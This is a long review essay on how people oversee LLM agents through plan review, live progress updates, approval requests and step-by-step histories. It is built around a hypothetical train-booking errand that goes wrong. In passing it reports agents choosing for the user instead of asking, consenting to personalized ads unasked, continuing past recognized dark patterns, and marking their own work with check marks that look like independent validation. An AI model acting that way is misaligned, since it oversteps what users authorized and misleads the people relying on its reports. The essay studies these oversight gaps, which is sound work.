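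| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6, 3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Supervision clearly helped with the trip to Japan. Under the plan, the agent was supposed to ask the user to choose an itinerary, but it usually chose one itself, and its choice conflicted with the request. People who supervised the run could override that choice, which raised the share of correct outcomes from 6% to only 23%.

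The currency exchange plan could only be fixed by editing it, and about one person in eight did so successfully. In the other five tasks, editing lowered the average grade. The alarm plan's grade fell the most, from 5.0 to 4.3 among people who edited without supervising. Of that group, 75% got a correct outcome, compared with 95% of people who only read the plan. The paper doesn't report which edits made the plan worse. One possible cause is that the plan's first heading says to set the alarm "for every day", while the detail beneath it says Monday to Friday. People trying to resolve that contradiction could easily have broken a working plan.

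Of the 703 edits people made with the buttons, 394 were deletions. The repair plan needed a deletion, but people also deleted steps from good plans. The researchers excluded four participants who had produced more than three low-quality plans, so the reported harm from editing may be slightly too low.

The drop in the average plan grade after editing is statistically significant, but the differences in the average share of correct outcomes are not. The added burden on users is clearer. On a standard workload questionnaire, people who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and people who supervised the run reported more effort. The researchers paid people who did both for ten minutes more than the estimated thirty. Editing also lowered people's confidence in the plan, and supervising lowered their confidence in the run. Neither falsely reassured people, but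 they didn't get better at telling good plans from bad.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building secure agents, bases its advice on these findings. For many critical systems, it recommends that the agent plan alone and the user supervise the run, with an expert approving the plan first only where the risk is highest. In the experiment, having the agent plan and the user supervise produced correct outcomes 53% of the time, compared with 54% when users did nothing. Supervision helped with one errand in which the agent made a wrong choice that users could see, but the findings support the advice less strongly than the guide suggests.

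The study compares reading a plan with editing one. The researchers report trust in the plan for all four groups, so the people who couldn't edit it evidently saw it too. No group received only the result, so we can't tell from the study whether a preview makes people more or less trusting. It would also be a mistake to cite it as evidence that showing plans misleads people.

### Why a plausible plan is hard to fault

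He and colleagues think people trusted the faulty plans because they looked plausible. All six had a clear structure and covered most of what the customer had asked for. One participant left most of the plans alone because "they looked fine", though a couple turned out to need changes. Most people in the Excel study also left the first plan unchanged.

A person reading a plan can compare it with her request, and the six plans match their requests fairly well. She can't compare it with the prices, itineraries and tools the agent will find when it starts. The flight plan includes the step "Select a suitable outbound flight", which nobody can object to until the agent names a flight. Ana's plan to pick the cheapest refundable fare is equally hard to fault because it doesn't mention the Saver. Reviewers of finished runs sometimes accept a wrong result because the process looked reasonable, and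 someone reviewing a plan doesn't yet have a result to check.

The currency errand gives some evidence for this. Of the 63 people who could neither edit nor supervise, seven distrusted the plan. After the run, which left out one of the two transactions, about 30 of the 63 distrusted the outcome. They had not simply become more suspicious, because their judgments of the alarm errand, where nearly all the runs were correct, were right 94% of the time. Over the six errands, their judgments of the outcome were right 66% of the time, compared with 54% if they had trusted every outcome. So people judged somewhat better once there was an outcome to check, although about half of them still trusted the incomplete currency exchange.

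It is still a conjecture that the plans misled people by looking plausible. The researchers did not vary how polished the plans looked, for example by giving some people the same faulty plan in a clumsy form, so we can't tell whether the neat layout persuaded people or they had no way to see the fault. If the layout persuaded them, a plainer plan or a warning might help, but if they lacked the facts, the agent would have to look up the fares before asking for approval.

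### Plans that can be checked on paper

Some planning problems give the reader all the facts needed to check a plan. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used one from a planning competition, in which a robot with two grippers moves balls between rooms. The rules, starting positions and goal are given, so a patient reader can follow the plan line by line and see whether every ball ends up in the right room.

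Thirty people judged two plans from each of four planners. One planner was a classical solver, a program that searches for a valid sequence of moves, and all its plans were correct. The other three used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and half of their plans were wrong. One gave only the plan, one added an explanation, and one rewrote the plan from a line the participant selected. Participants accepted or rejected each plan and rated their trust in the planner from 1 to 7, before and after learning more about the plan.

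Participants judged 88% of the solver's plans correctly and 76% of those from the plain GPT-4o planner. The solver's plans were all correct, so participants wrongly rejected about 12% of them. If they wrongly rejected GPT-4o's correct plans at the same rate, they identified nearly two-thirds of its faulty ones. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it is far above the 14% of faulty plans that people distrusted in the errand study. It fits the idea that people can find faults when they have the facts.

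Explanations raised correct judgments from 76% to 88%, a statistically significant gain, but made no significant difference to trust. After seeing a rewritten plan, people rated their trust at 4.45, compared with 3.85 for the plain planner, and their correct judgments fell to 69%, but neither change was statistically significant. Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest that people may have examined a rewritten plan less critically because they assumed the planner had corrected itself. If that holds up in a larger study, a button for revising plans could falsely reassure users.

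The result for explanations is weaker than it looks because each explanation stated whether the plan was correct, for instance that it was wrong because the robot never moved a certain ball. The researchers wrote these explanations by hand and showed them before participants accepted or rejected the plan. With the plain planner, participants learned the answer only after deciding. The study therefore compared people who had the answer with people who didn't, and it doesn't show that an agent's own explanation would help anyone find a fault. Even the people who had the answer got about one judgment in eight wrong.

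### Newer plans, and prompts to question them

GPT-3.5-turbo was already old when He and colleagues published their results. Current models plan and act much better, so the failure rates in the tables are weak evidence about today's agents. The results on human judgment may stay relevant for longer, because everyone who only read the plans judged the same six texts. A stronger model should produce fewer faulty plans, but the remaining faults could be harder to see, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment with such a model.

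*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) studies the related skill of repairing plans. Participants received initial plans for a team of agents, some with errors, and had to revise them and produce the right answer. People who know they are supposed to repair a plan are likely to search harder for errors than people who must decide whether it needs repair.

The closest later test is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). A cognitive forcing function is an interruption that makes users think before they can continue. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed five pieces of writing by GPT-4o, such as an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article, along with the plan behind each. The researchers put a plausible error into three of the plans. One had a wrong step, one lacked a step, and one had irrelevant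 extra steps. Each finished text contained the same error as its plan.

The control group clicked a button to proceed. A second group had to choose a step and say what the AI seemed to have assumed there. A third had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed, and a fourth did both. Everyone then wrote feedback, which the researchers checked against the planted errors.

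People judged the pieces with errors less accurately than those without. Overreliance was lowest among those who answered the question about assumptions and highest among those who answered the what-if question. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed reliably from the control group. The paper's summary says that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but the results don't show that it worked better than asking no question. Participants rated the two questions together as most helpful.

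A statistical model in the appendix, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, ranks the groups in the reverse order of the main results. It puts accuracy at 33% for the question about assumptions, 42% for both questions, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if question. It also reverses the results for the tasks, with higher accuracy where there was an error to find. The most likely explanation is that the model predicted the chance of a wrong answer instead of a right one. If so, the question about assumptions helped more than the main results indicate, but it would be unwise to build a product on either version until Ghosh and colleagues clarify the point.

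Their follow-up interviews with twelve people give a better idea of how such a question might work. One participant had skimmed the draft and didn't know how to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, the participant went back to one step and realized that the AI had relied on information that wasn't in the source material. A similar question might have helped Ana if it had led her to ask what the agent took "refundable" to mean. But she would have had to choose the right step, and unlike a user approving a plan beforehand, the participants in this study could see the finished text.

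## Progress displays and approval requests while the agent works

Ana could find nothing wrong with the plan because it didn't specify a fare. Once the agent reaches the railway's site, it chooses from actual fares, and a user who looks at the right moment can see it pick the Saver before it spends any money. The choice can appear in running messages about steps and interim results, or in a request to approve a single action.

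### What each display asks of the user

An agent keeps working whether or not the user reads its progress messages, so the user has to decide when to look, and a message such as "Comparing fares" may stay on the screen for only a few seconds. Products differ in how much they report. According to *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026), in 2025 the coding tool Cursor worked almost silently and showed details on request, the agent Manus narrated each step, and the search service Perplexity listed its planned steps but not its interim results.

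When an agent requests approval, it waits for the user's answer. This interrupts the user, who has to judge an action that hasn't happened yet from the information in the request. To limit the interruptions, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests separating steps that only read something, which may need no confirmation, from steps that change something, which may need it.

Under this rule, the agent asks Ana for approval only once, before it pays, because selecting a fare in the booking form changes nothing at the railway. By then it has already made its mistake, and Ana can stop the purchase only if the request includes the terms of the fare. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that if an agent asks after it has done something irreversible, the request only notifies the user and gives them no control.

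The person who answers an agent's request may not be the person who gave it the task. Microsoft's prerelease documentation for its computer-use agents describes a setting that sends requests for confirmation or missing information to a named supervisor. A colleague who approved Ana's payment might not know that she needed a refundable ticket.

People who use agents for work don't watch every run equally closely. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that watching in real time was one of four kinds of oversight, along with setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent and reviewing the result. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adjusted how closely they watched to the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. One said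 that following an agent too closely turns its user into "more of a maintainer of AI."

### Spoken updates in a car

Kirmayr and colleagues, three of whom work for BMW, tested progress messages in a car mock-up with 45 participants, all from one car company. Each participant sat in the driver's seat, with a speaker, a tablet on the centre console and a simulated road on a screen ahead, and read eight requests aloud. One request was to drive to a Mr. Bergheim, whose address was in an email, and to add a charging stop if the battery would fall below 10%.

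For half of the requests, the assistant made a clicking sound, displayed a message that it was planning, and then said nothing until it gave its full answer. For the other half, it reported a planned step or an interim result every five seconds, aloud and on the tablet, and finished with a shorter summary. Three-step tasks took 26 seconds and six-step tasks took 45 seconds, with or without updates. The assistant was a script that gave everyone the same responses at the same times.

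In half of the tasks, participants also had to keep the simulated car in its lane by clicking a mouse whenever it drifted. This dual-task design tests whether updates that help people who are only waiting become a burden when they are busy with something else.

The table shows how ratings changed when the assistant gave updates. The average changes are the midpoints of the published confidence intervals.

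| Rating | Scale | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 to 7 | +1.2 | 0.90 to 1.54 |
| Trust | 1 to 7 | +0.3 | 0.01 to 0.60 |
| Overall impression | −3 to +3 | +0.4 | 0.04 to 0.66 |
| Control and predictability | −3 to +3 | +0.4 | 0.07 to 0.72 |
| Detecting and handling risks | −3 to +3 | +0.7 | 0.35 to 1.10 |
| Workload | 0 to 100 | −4.4 | −8.54 to −0.35 |

Updates had their largest effect on perceived speed, although the assistant was no faster. They also led to a smaller drop in speed ratings on longer tasks. The average rating fell from 4.10 for the shorter tasks to 3.62 for the longer ones without updates, but only from 5.19 to 4.97 with them.

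Kirmayr and colleagues expected the updates to increase workload, since people had to listen several times instead of once, but workload fell slightly, mainly because people were less frustrated. Mental demand and time pressure did not change significantly. One participant said the information was the same, "but a complete dump is harder to absorb."

The benefits were similar with and without the driving task. But driving barely raised the workload ratings, so the task may have been too easy to reveal any drawback of the updates. All the outcomes were ratings, and a driver who finds the updates pleasant may still steer worse while listening to them.

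### Trust without errors to catch

The study did not measure whether people noticed the assistant's errors, because the researchers planted none. They also told participants beforehand that they were studying how the assistant gave feedback, not how well it performed. The rise in trust therefore doesn't show that trust became better calibrated. The assistant did the same work in both versions, but people rated it as more reliable and better at handling risks when it gave updates on that work. Those higher ratings reflect false reassurance if the updates would not also have helped people catch mistakes.

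The updates might have helped. In the long task, the assistant said after about ten seconds that it had found Lukas Bergheim in the contacts. A driver who meant a different Bergheim could have objected then, whereas the silent assistant only began its answer after 33 seconds. Ana would have had a similar chance if her agent had reported "Saver fare, free changes, no refund" while it was working, but not if it had only reported "Comparing fares".

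When Kirmayr and colleagues interviewed the participants afterward, many wanted the assistant to say less once it had proved reliable. They still wanted detail for requests that were new, ambiguous or risky, such as anything involving email, and they wanted a mute button for when they had music on or passengers in the car. The researchers recommend that assistants start with detailed updates and give less detail as they prove reliable.

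A weakness of this advice is that users can count only the errors they notice. Ana would remember the Saver ticket as a success unless she tried to return it. Kirmayr and colleagues suggest that a system could estimate its own reliability from how often the user accepts, corrects or interrupts its work. Such a system would count every mistake the user missed as evidence that it could show less detail. Bringing the detail back for ambiguous requests is also difficult, because, as the researchers note, detecting ambiguity remains an open problem. Ana's agent did not treat "refundable" as ambiguous.

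It is unclear how far the results apply to other agents. Kirmayr and colleagues limit their recommendations to runs of up to about a minute, since users wouldn't listen to half an hour of updates. They expect updates to interfere more when they use the same channel as the user's own work, as with writing or coding. They also didn't test a bare signal such as "working on it", so the study can't separate the effect of the content from the effect of hearing anything at all.

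### Watching an agent use a website

A user watching a browser agent live has to follow the agent's written commentary and the page it is acting on. Both change as she watches, and she can spot a mismatch only by looking at both. If she is reading "Comparing fares" when the agent clicks "Saver", she will miss the line of text under the button.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people supervising AI agents on websites designed to mislead. A dark pattern is a design that steers users toward a choice they might not otherwise make, such as a box already ticked in the company's favour. The researchers built 16 types into test websites and first tried six agents on them. The agents often failed to recognize the patterns, and sometimes recognized one but continued anyway to finish the task.

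The researchers then compared the best of these agents working alone, people doing the tasks themselves, and people supervising the agent. Supervisors could watch each action, override it and let the agent resume. Supervision helped the agent avoid more of the dark patterns, but not all of them. The researchers found that supervising increased people's mental load and narrowed their attention, an effect they call attentional tunneling. They also found that the controls gave people too little power to intervene.

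Narrowed attention is a particular problem for live displays because the user can't look at everything before the agent moves on. A user watching whether the agent is making progress may not notice what it agrees to along the way. In one test, an agent running on GPT-4o had to subscribe to a content creator. It wrongly concluded that the task required accepting personalized advertising and ticked the box without asking for confirmation. An approval request would have prevented this, but an agent won't send one if it doesn't recognize that the choice is the user's to make. Software that requires approval for certain types of action, such as payments, doesn't rely on the agent to recognize this, but it misses consequential choices of other types.

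Live monitoring still has an advantage over any review afterward because the user can step in before the damage is done. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), from the research institute Data & Society, makes this case but adds that users can intervene usefully only if they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing and can control it. It warns that people who lack these things become "liability sponges", who are blamed for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

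### Preventing bad actions and catching them

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of supervising an agent with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how much users delegated and how closely they stayed involved, and some were built around a plan. The researchers measured how often the agent took a problematic action and how often users successfully intervened once such an action was visible.

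The choice of strategy affected how often the agent took problematic actions more reliably than it affected how often users stopped them. With plan-based strategies, the agent took fewer problematic actions, but users' success in stopping those that occurred did not improve as much. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in 20 errands out of 100 and users stop a quarter of the attempts, so 15 get through. If planning cuts the attempts to eight, only six get through, even though users still stop just a quarter of them.

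This agrees with the evidence on plans so far. People who plan with an agent tell it more about what they want, and that alone could prevent some bad actions. The result is weaker evidence that planning doesn't make users more alert, because a strategy that prevents most bad actions leaves users few to catch. With 48 people spread over four strategies, a moderate improvement in catching them could easily go undetected.

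Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure. The clearest differences were in trust, and they depended on the context. The interviews suggest that one reason people failed to intervene, even when they had the controls to do so, was that they did not always recognize when a risky moment called for their judgment. In Ana's errand, the decision that needed her judgment was the choice of fare, but nothing on her screen at that point suggested that she had anything to decide. The payment looks like the moment for judgment instead, because it involves money and the agent stops for it.

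### How developers answer approval requests

Coding agents ask for approval more often than most other agents, for example before they run a command or read a file. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how they respond to these requests. The researchers recruited them in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform. They excluded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished implausibly fast. The remaining respondents lived in 25 countries, although 64% were in the United States, and half used agents every day.

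The survey asked respondents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. The table shows how many often did so for at least one type.

| Developers | Often approved at least one type without close review |
|---|---|
| All 203 | 64% |
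| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (105) | 61% |
| Reviewed less of it carefully (97) | 67% |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice (147) | 70% |
| Knew of none (46) | 43% |

Reviewing code carefully made little difference to how people handled requests. The gap between 61% and 67% could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues point out that a reviewer can return to a finished change, while a person answering a request has to predict what a command will do, often in the middle of other work. Some of the command's effects may never appear in the code.

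People who knew about incidents tended to approve requests less carefully, even after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often they had used agents. But one practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that "horror stories" had made them more cautious. Both can be true, since people who approve many requests may also hear more stories. A survey conducted at one point in time can't show whether the knowledge or the less careful approval came first.

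Developers who gave agents more freedom tended to check approval requests less closely, and they used no more safeguards than others did. They may be watching the work instead. In the survey, 57% said they followed the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Wu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's usage records, in which experienced users of Claude Code auto-approved actions more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

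Developers' reasons for stepping in suggest that approval requests cover only part of what goes wrong. The most common were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command, the kind of action approval requests are designed to stop. Ana's agent also misunderstood its task, and the payment it asked her to approve was not risky in itself.

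Few developers make up for skimming a request by checking the record later. Only 41 of the 203 (20%) logged or audited what their agents did. Claude Code, which 79% of them used, already writes a detailed log of each session, so many evidently had a record they didn't read. Yet when the researchers asked what would make them give agents more freedom, 35% of those who gave a usable answer wanted to see more of what the agent does and why, and one asked for "a persistent, reviewable action log".

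These figures are for self-reported habits, and the survey didn't count mistakes. Wu and colleagues say that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. They did not ask which actions people had approved in advance through their settings. The 64% is high partly because one type of action out of seven was enough for a person to be included.

### Repeated requests and previews of effects

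Wu and colleagues hypothesize that developers review approval requests less closely as the number in a session grows, and they leave this for others to test. They cite research in which people paid less attention to a security warning each time it reappeared. Engagement with an agent's output also seems to decline over the course of a task. But nobody in the survey reported how many requests they received, so it can't show whether later requests got less attention. If the hypothesis is right, a product that asks for approval at every step may protect its users less than one that asks only for payments and deletions.

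Another hypothesis is that previewing an action's changes in the approval request leads to closer review and better decisions, not just more confidence. The survey offers some support for this, since developers who inspected line-by-line displays of code changes were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to personal data, without much scrutiny. Wu and colleagues think this may be because such a display gives developers something concrete to check. But careful people may both inspect the displays and scrutinize requests, so an experiment to test the hypothesis would have to assign the previews at random and plant some harmful actions among the harmless ones. Counting clicks on the approval button would not be enough, since a person can click it without reading.

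A useful preview for Ana would have been "Pay €41. Saver fare, no refund after purchase." Who writes a preview matters as much as what it covers. The agent believed the ticket was refundable and would probably have written that in the preview. The text would have had to come from the railway's own page.

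## Step-by-step histories read after the run

Ana approved the payment and the agent bought the ticket. Now that the run is over, she can read the action history at her own pace, but the payment has already gone through.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied how well people find errors by reading these histories. They used Magentic-UI, which is a research prototype, but its history has the usual parts of a commercial one. They first watched twelve people use that history, then tried three shorter designs with a group of twelve that included eight of the same people. Finally, they tested a redesigned history against the original with twelve new participants. All the participants worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with agents, so they were probably better prepared than most users.

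### The history and the aquarium passes

Magentic-UI shows its history in two panels. The text panel lists the task, the steps of the plan, a description of every action and, at the end, the final answer. When the user collapses a group of actions, the panel shows a summary of the group. The other panel shows screenshots the software took at regular intervals, and an icon beside an action opens its screenshot.

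In the opening sessions, participants started three tasks at once, which encouraged them to look away and come back. The researchers chose tasks that sometimes led the agent into errors, so the results do not show how often it fails in general. The table covers only the attempts that finished and leaves out eleven that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

| Task | Finished attempts | Correct | Acceptable | Wrong |
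|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in the cart | 9 | 8 | – | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 10 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Work out the saving from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 2 | – | 10 |

These results reflect the person and the agent working together, since participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. In ten of the twelve aquarium attempts, neither the person nor the agent got the sum right.

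The aquarium task concerns a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, who expect to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. They want to know how much they would save with annual passes:

saving = 4 × (one day's tickets for the family) − price of the passes

The arithmetic is easy, but the prices are hard to get right. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Because the family goes four times, an estimate $5 too low for one child makes the saving $20 too small. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them found the right answer.

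Ticket prices also changed from day to day, and the three people who noticed this each wanted a different calculation, one using the average price, one the highest and one only weekend prices. Washington State residents pay a different price, which the website shows only if the buyer ticks a box. The agent normally did not tick it. Two participants found out that it had treated them as non-residents, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

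Such errors are hard to find in the history. It has an entry for every click, but an estimate happens between clicks, so it appears only if the agent comments on it. A box the agent never ticked leaves no entry. Similarly, most of the wrong recipe lists came from the agent not scrolling down to the site's appetizer section, although the heading was visible on the screen. Ana's history does show her agent's mistake, because the mistake was a click.

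An agent's unstated assumptions can also differ from one errand to the next. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington for the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, but that they lived elsewhere for the aquarium. Neither assumption looks strange on its own, and each time the agent made the one that took the least work.

Nine of the twelve participants found the text, plans or screenshots too long or repetitive. Four concentrated on the final answer, and four looked further only when something in it seemed unlikely. Checking only what seems unlikely saves time, but it can't catch a wrong youth price, because a saving that is wrong by $20 looks as plausible as the right one.

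### Three shorter designs

A history that is too long to read can be summarized, but the summary can hide the step that mattered, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore linked each of their three summaries to screenshots with the relevant part highlighted in yellow, and kept the full history open beside it.

The Flowchart design shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. For Ana, the boxes might be "Search Friday trains", "Compare fares", "Select refundable fare" and "Pay". Clicking a box opens the screenshots for that action.

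The Citation design is a short paragraph that gives the answer, the reasons for it and an outline of how the agent reached it. Each underlined phrase opens a screenshot. Ana might read that the agent booked the 11:25 because it was the cheapest refundable option, with "refundable" underlined.

The Specification design leaves out most of the process and breaks the request into requirements, each with a box that is ticked or empty. Ana's requirements would be a Friday train, an arrival before noon and a refundable ticket. The design then lists assumptions below them, which are choices that affect the result but would have been hard to list beforehand. For the museum passes, one assumption was that the family would bring no guests.

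Participants had to imagine they had given the agent a task and had come back to the finished run. Each person judged three runs with each design, two with a wrong result and one with a right one. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and imply that one judgment is missing for each design.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
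|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results judged correctly | 39% (9 of 23) | 52% (12 of 23) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| Right results judged correctly | 92% (11 of 12) | 83% (10 of 12) | 100% (12 of 12) |
| Average time on wrong results | 7 min 7 s | 4 min 54 s | 9 min 2 s |
| Average time on right results | 5 min 20 s | 9 min 34 s | 8 min 12 s |

Specification did best and Flowchart worst, but the gap on wrong results is only six judgments, and each design was tested on different tasks. One wrong result under Flowchart was a link to dog genome files in a different database from the one in the answer key, which is hard to recognize as wrong without knowing the field. One under Specification was the claim that no gym near Tompkins Square Park in New York offers classes before 7 a.m., which many readers would doubt whichever display they saw.

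The researchers also scored the designs unevenly, counting "Insufficient information to confirm" as a correct answer for both wrong results under Citation but for only one of the two under each of the other designs. Someone who gave that answer for the other wrong result scored zero without having accepted that result, so Flowchart's 39% doesn't mean that people accepted the wrong result in the other 61% of cases.

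Reviewing the agent's work took a long time, partly because participants were thinking aloud and typing their reasons. It averaged 6.5 minutes with both Flowchart and Citation, and 8.7 with Specification. Before each task, participants had estimated how long it would take them to do it themselves, and the averages for the three designs were between 7.1 and 7.7 minutes. These were guesses on a scale that stopped at "10+", but for these tasks a careful review saved little or no time.

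Participants also ranked the three designs and the original Magentic-UI history. Specification came first in overall preference, with an average rank of 2.08, and the original came last, with 3.00. Participants wanted a shorter history to read, but when the researchers asked eight of them which would best help them check a result, the original came first, with 2.00, because of its detail.

Participants also opened the original history more often with Specification, eight times compared with four for Flowchart and two for Citation. Some complained that the list of requirements was disconnected from the process, and one called it "really more confusing" and went through the whole run instead. This disconnection may be part of why the design did well. The researchers suggest testing whether the missing context makes people think harder. If it does, a version that is easier to follow might lose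 the benefit.

### How a reasonable process persuades people

Half of the participants defended a wrong result by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Another wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical" and concluded that the answer was correct.

Reading an agent's steps can reveal a faulty method. One task asked for hikes in Yellowstone recommended by people with children, and a participant rightly rejected the result because the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. But an agent can also make a mistake while following a good method. Ana's flowchart would show the steps she would have taken herself, including "Select refundable fare". The agent went wrong at that step, but the flowchart would label it the same way whichever button the agent clicked.

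Five participants also said they trusted correct results because the process seemed reasonable. If the process seems reasonable whether the result is right or wrong, seeing it makes people more willing to accept results without helping them tell which ones are correct. This may explain why Flowchart, which puts the process first, did worst on wrong results, though differences between the tasks could also explain it.

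The mere presence of evidence persuaded four participants. One who accepted a wrong result wrote that "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of." Five didn't open all the screenshots when a claim had several. Neither habit is unique to this agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which users took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy and experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

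### The redesigned history

For the experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the full history with the Specification design. The combined version kept the text and screenshots and added highlights and links to the websites. Below the text, it showed the answer, a short summary in the Citation style, and the requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Icons beside each item opened the passages, screenshots or code that supported it, and clicking a highlight led back to the item.

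The designers hoped that readers could start from their request and go straight to the few places that mattered. Ana would click the icon beside "refundable" and see a screenshot of the fare page showing "Free changes. No refund." The older history contained the same screenshot, but she had to search for it.

Each participant judged four finished runs with each display, half of which had wrong results. In one of these, the agent calculated that annual passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art would save a group $195, when the right answer was $265. In another, it reported that no film met the user's conditions, although one did. The agent now ran on GPT-5. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and gave reasons for each judgment. A timer turned red after five minutes but did not stop them.

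The table gives the main results. The effect size, Hedges' g, is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| | Original history | Redesign | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per judgment | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
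| Time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, all judgments | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | about 0 to 1.88 |

The paper doesn't print the counts behind these averages, but arithmetic recovers them:

| | Original history | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result, flagged | 13 | 13 |
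| Wrong result, accepted | 11 | 11 |
| Right result, accepted | 22 | 24 |
| Right result, flagged | 2 | 0 |

People caught 54% of the errors with either display. The sample is too small to show that the redesign makes no difference. A rough calculation that treats the judgments as independent gives a margin of about 28 percentage points either way, so the redesign could help or hurt substantially.

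According to the paper's abstract, the new design reduced the time people spent finding errors. The saving was 41 seconds per caught error, but the interval includes zero, and the average saving over all judgments was 12 seconds. A saving is plausible, since several participants said the links and highlights helped them get through the material. One had struggled to find a small detail on a crowded screenshot in the original display.

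Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that confidence improved more than accuracy in the experiment. This fairly describes the averages, but the evidence that misplaced confidence rose is even weaker than its interval suggests. The interval was calculated as if each missed error came from a different person, but the same twelve people supplied all of them. People may also have missed different errors with the two displays. The result is a good reason to run a larger study, but it is weak evidence about histories in general.

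Participants' reasons suggest why better navigation did not help them catch more errors. Nine of the twelve checked things that were clearly right or wrong, such as the sums, and four compared the screenshots with the text, but they missed errors elsewhere. In the aquarium task, a person who checked only the multiplication would find it correct even if the agent had used the wrong price.

People in the experiment were probably more careful than they would be at home, because they knew their job was to judge the result and many used the web to do the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, especially if little was at stake. The 54% may therefore be close to the best these displays can do for such tasks. The experiment didn't measure the history's effect, because nobody judged the answers without seeing a history.

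### Green check marks

The researchers suspect that the check marks contributed to the false confidence. If Ana sees one beside "refundable", she has little reason to click the icon, although the screenshot behind it would expose the mistake. Readers had no way of knowing that the mark came from the agent's own reasoning, because it looked like the result of a separate check. *When Agents Act Unwatched* calls this risk substitution, where the system that did the work also validates it.

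One participant distrusted the marks for this reason, saying the system "just seems like it's 100% confident". Another accepted the result because the plan, requirements and assumptions seemed sensible. A sensible list of requirements shows that the agent understood the request, but is no evidence that it met them. A third participant expected to check only some of the requirements because there were so many.

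The experiment can't confirm the suspicion that the check marks raised confidence, because the redesign also added highlights, links, a summary and a list of assumptions. To isolate the effect of the marks, researchers would have to show some people the same display without them. In a later study, confidence rose even though the display had no check marks.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) began with 96 finished runs by web agents. Two researchers judged that, of the about twelve steps in an average run, only three were needed to check how the agent had reached its answer. The rest were homepages, scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. The HANSEL tool has a language model pick out the web pages that the agent relied on, then opens them live with the agent's filters and search terms in place and the relevant parts highlighted. If the agent looked for apartments in Highland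 Park but the user wanted Detroit, she can see the wrong town in the search box and change it there.

The model found 86% of the pages the researchers had marked as evidence, and they had marked 80% of the pages it chose. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did this selection by hand, but products would have to automate it.

Fourteen people recruited through a university then checked eight finished runs, half of which had wrong answers. They used HANSEL for four and an ordinary display with source links for the other four. Both displays included the step-by-step history. Participants had to submit the right answer rather than accept or reject the agent's.

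| | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer submitted, all runs | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Right answer submitted, agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Right answer submitted, agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Time when the submitted answer was right | 168 s | 130 s |
| Confidence, 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

HANSEL clearly saved time. The gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance, and on runs where the agent was wrong, it was two more right answers out of 28. Users' confidence rose by 1.2 points, about the same as the rise for missed errors in the Magentic-UI experiment. Zhang and colleagues don't report confidence separately for right and wrong submissions, so some of the increase with HANSEL may have been justified.

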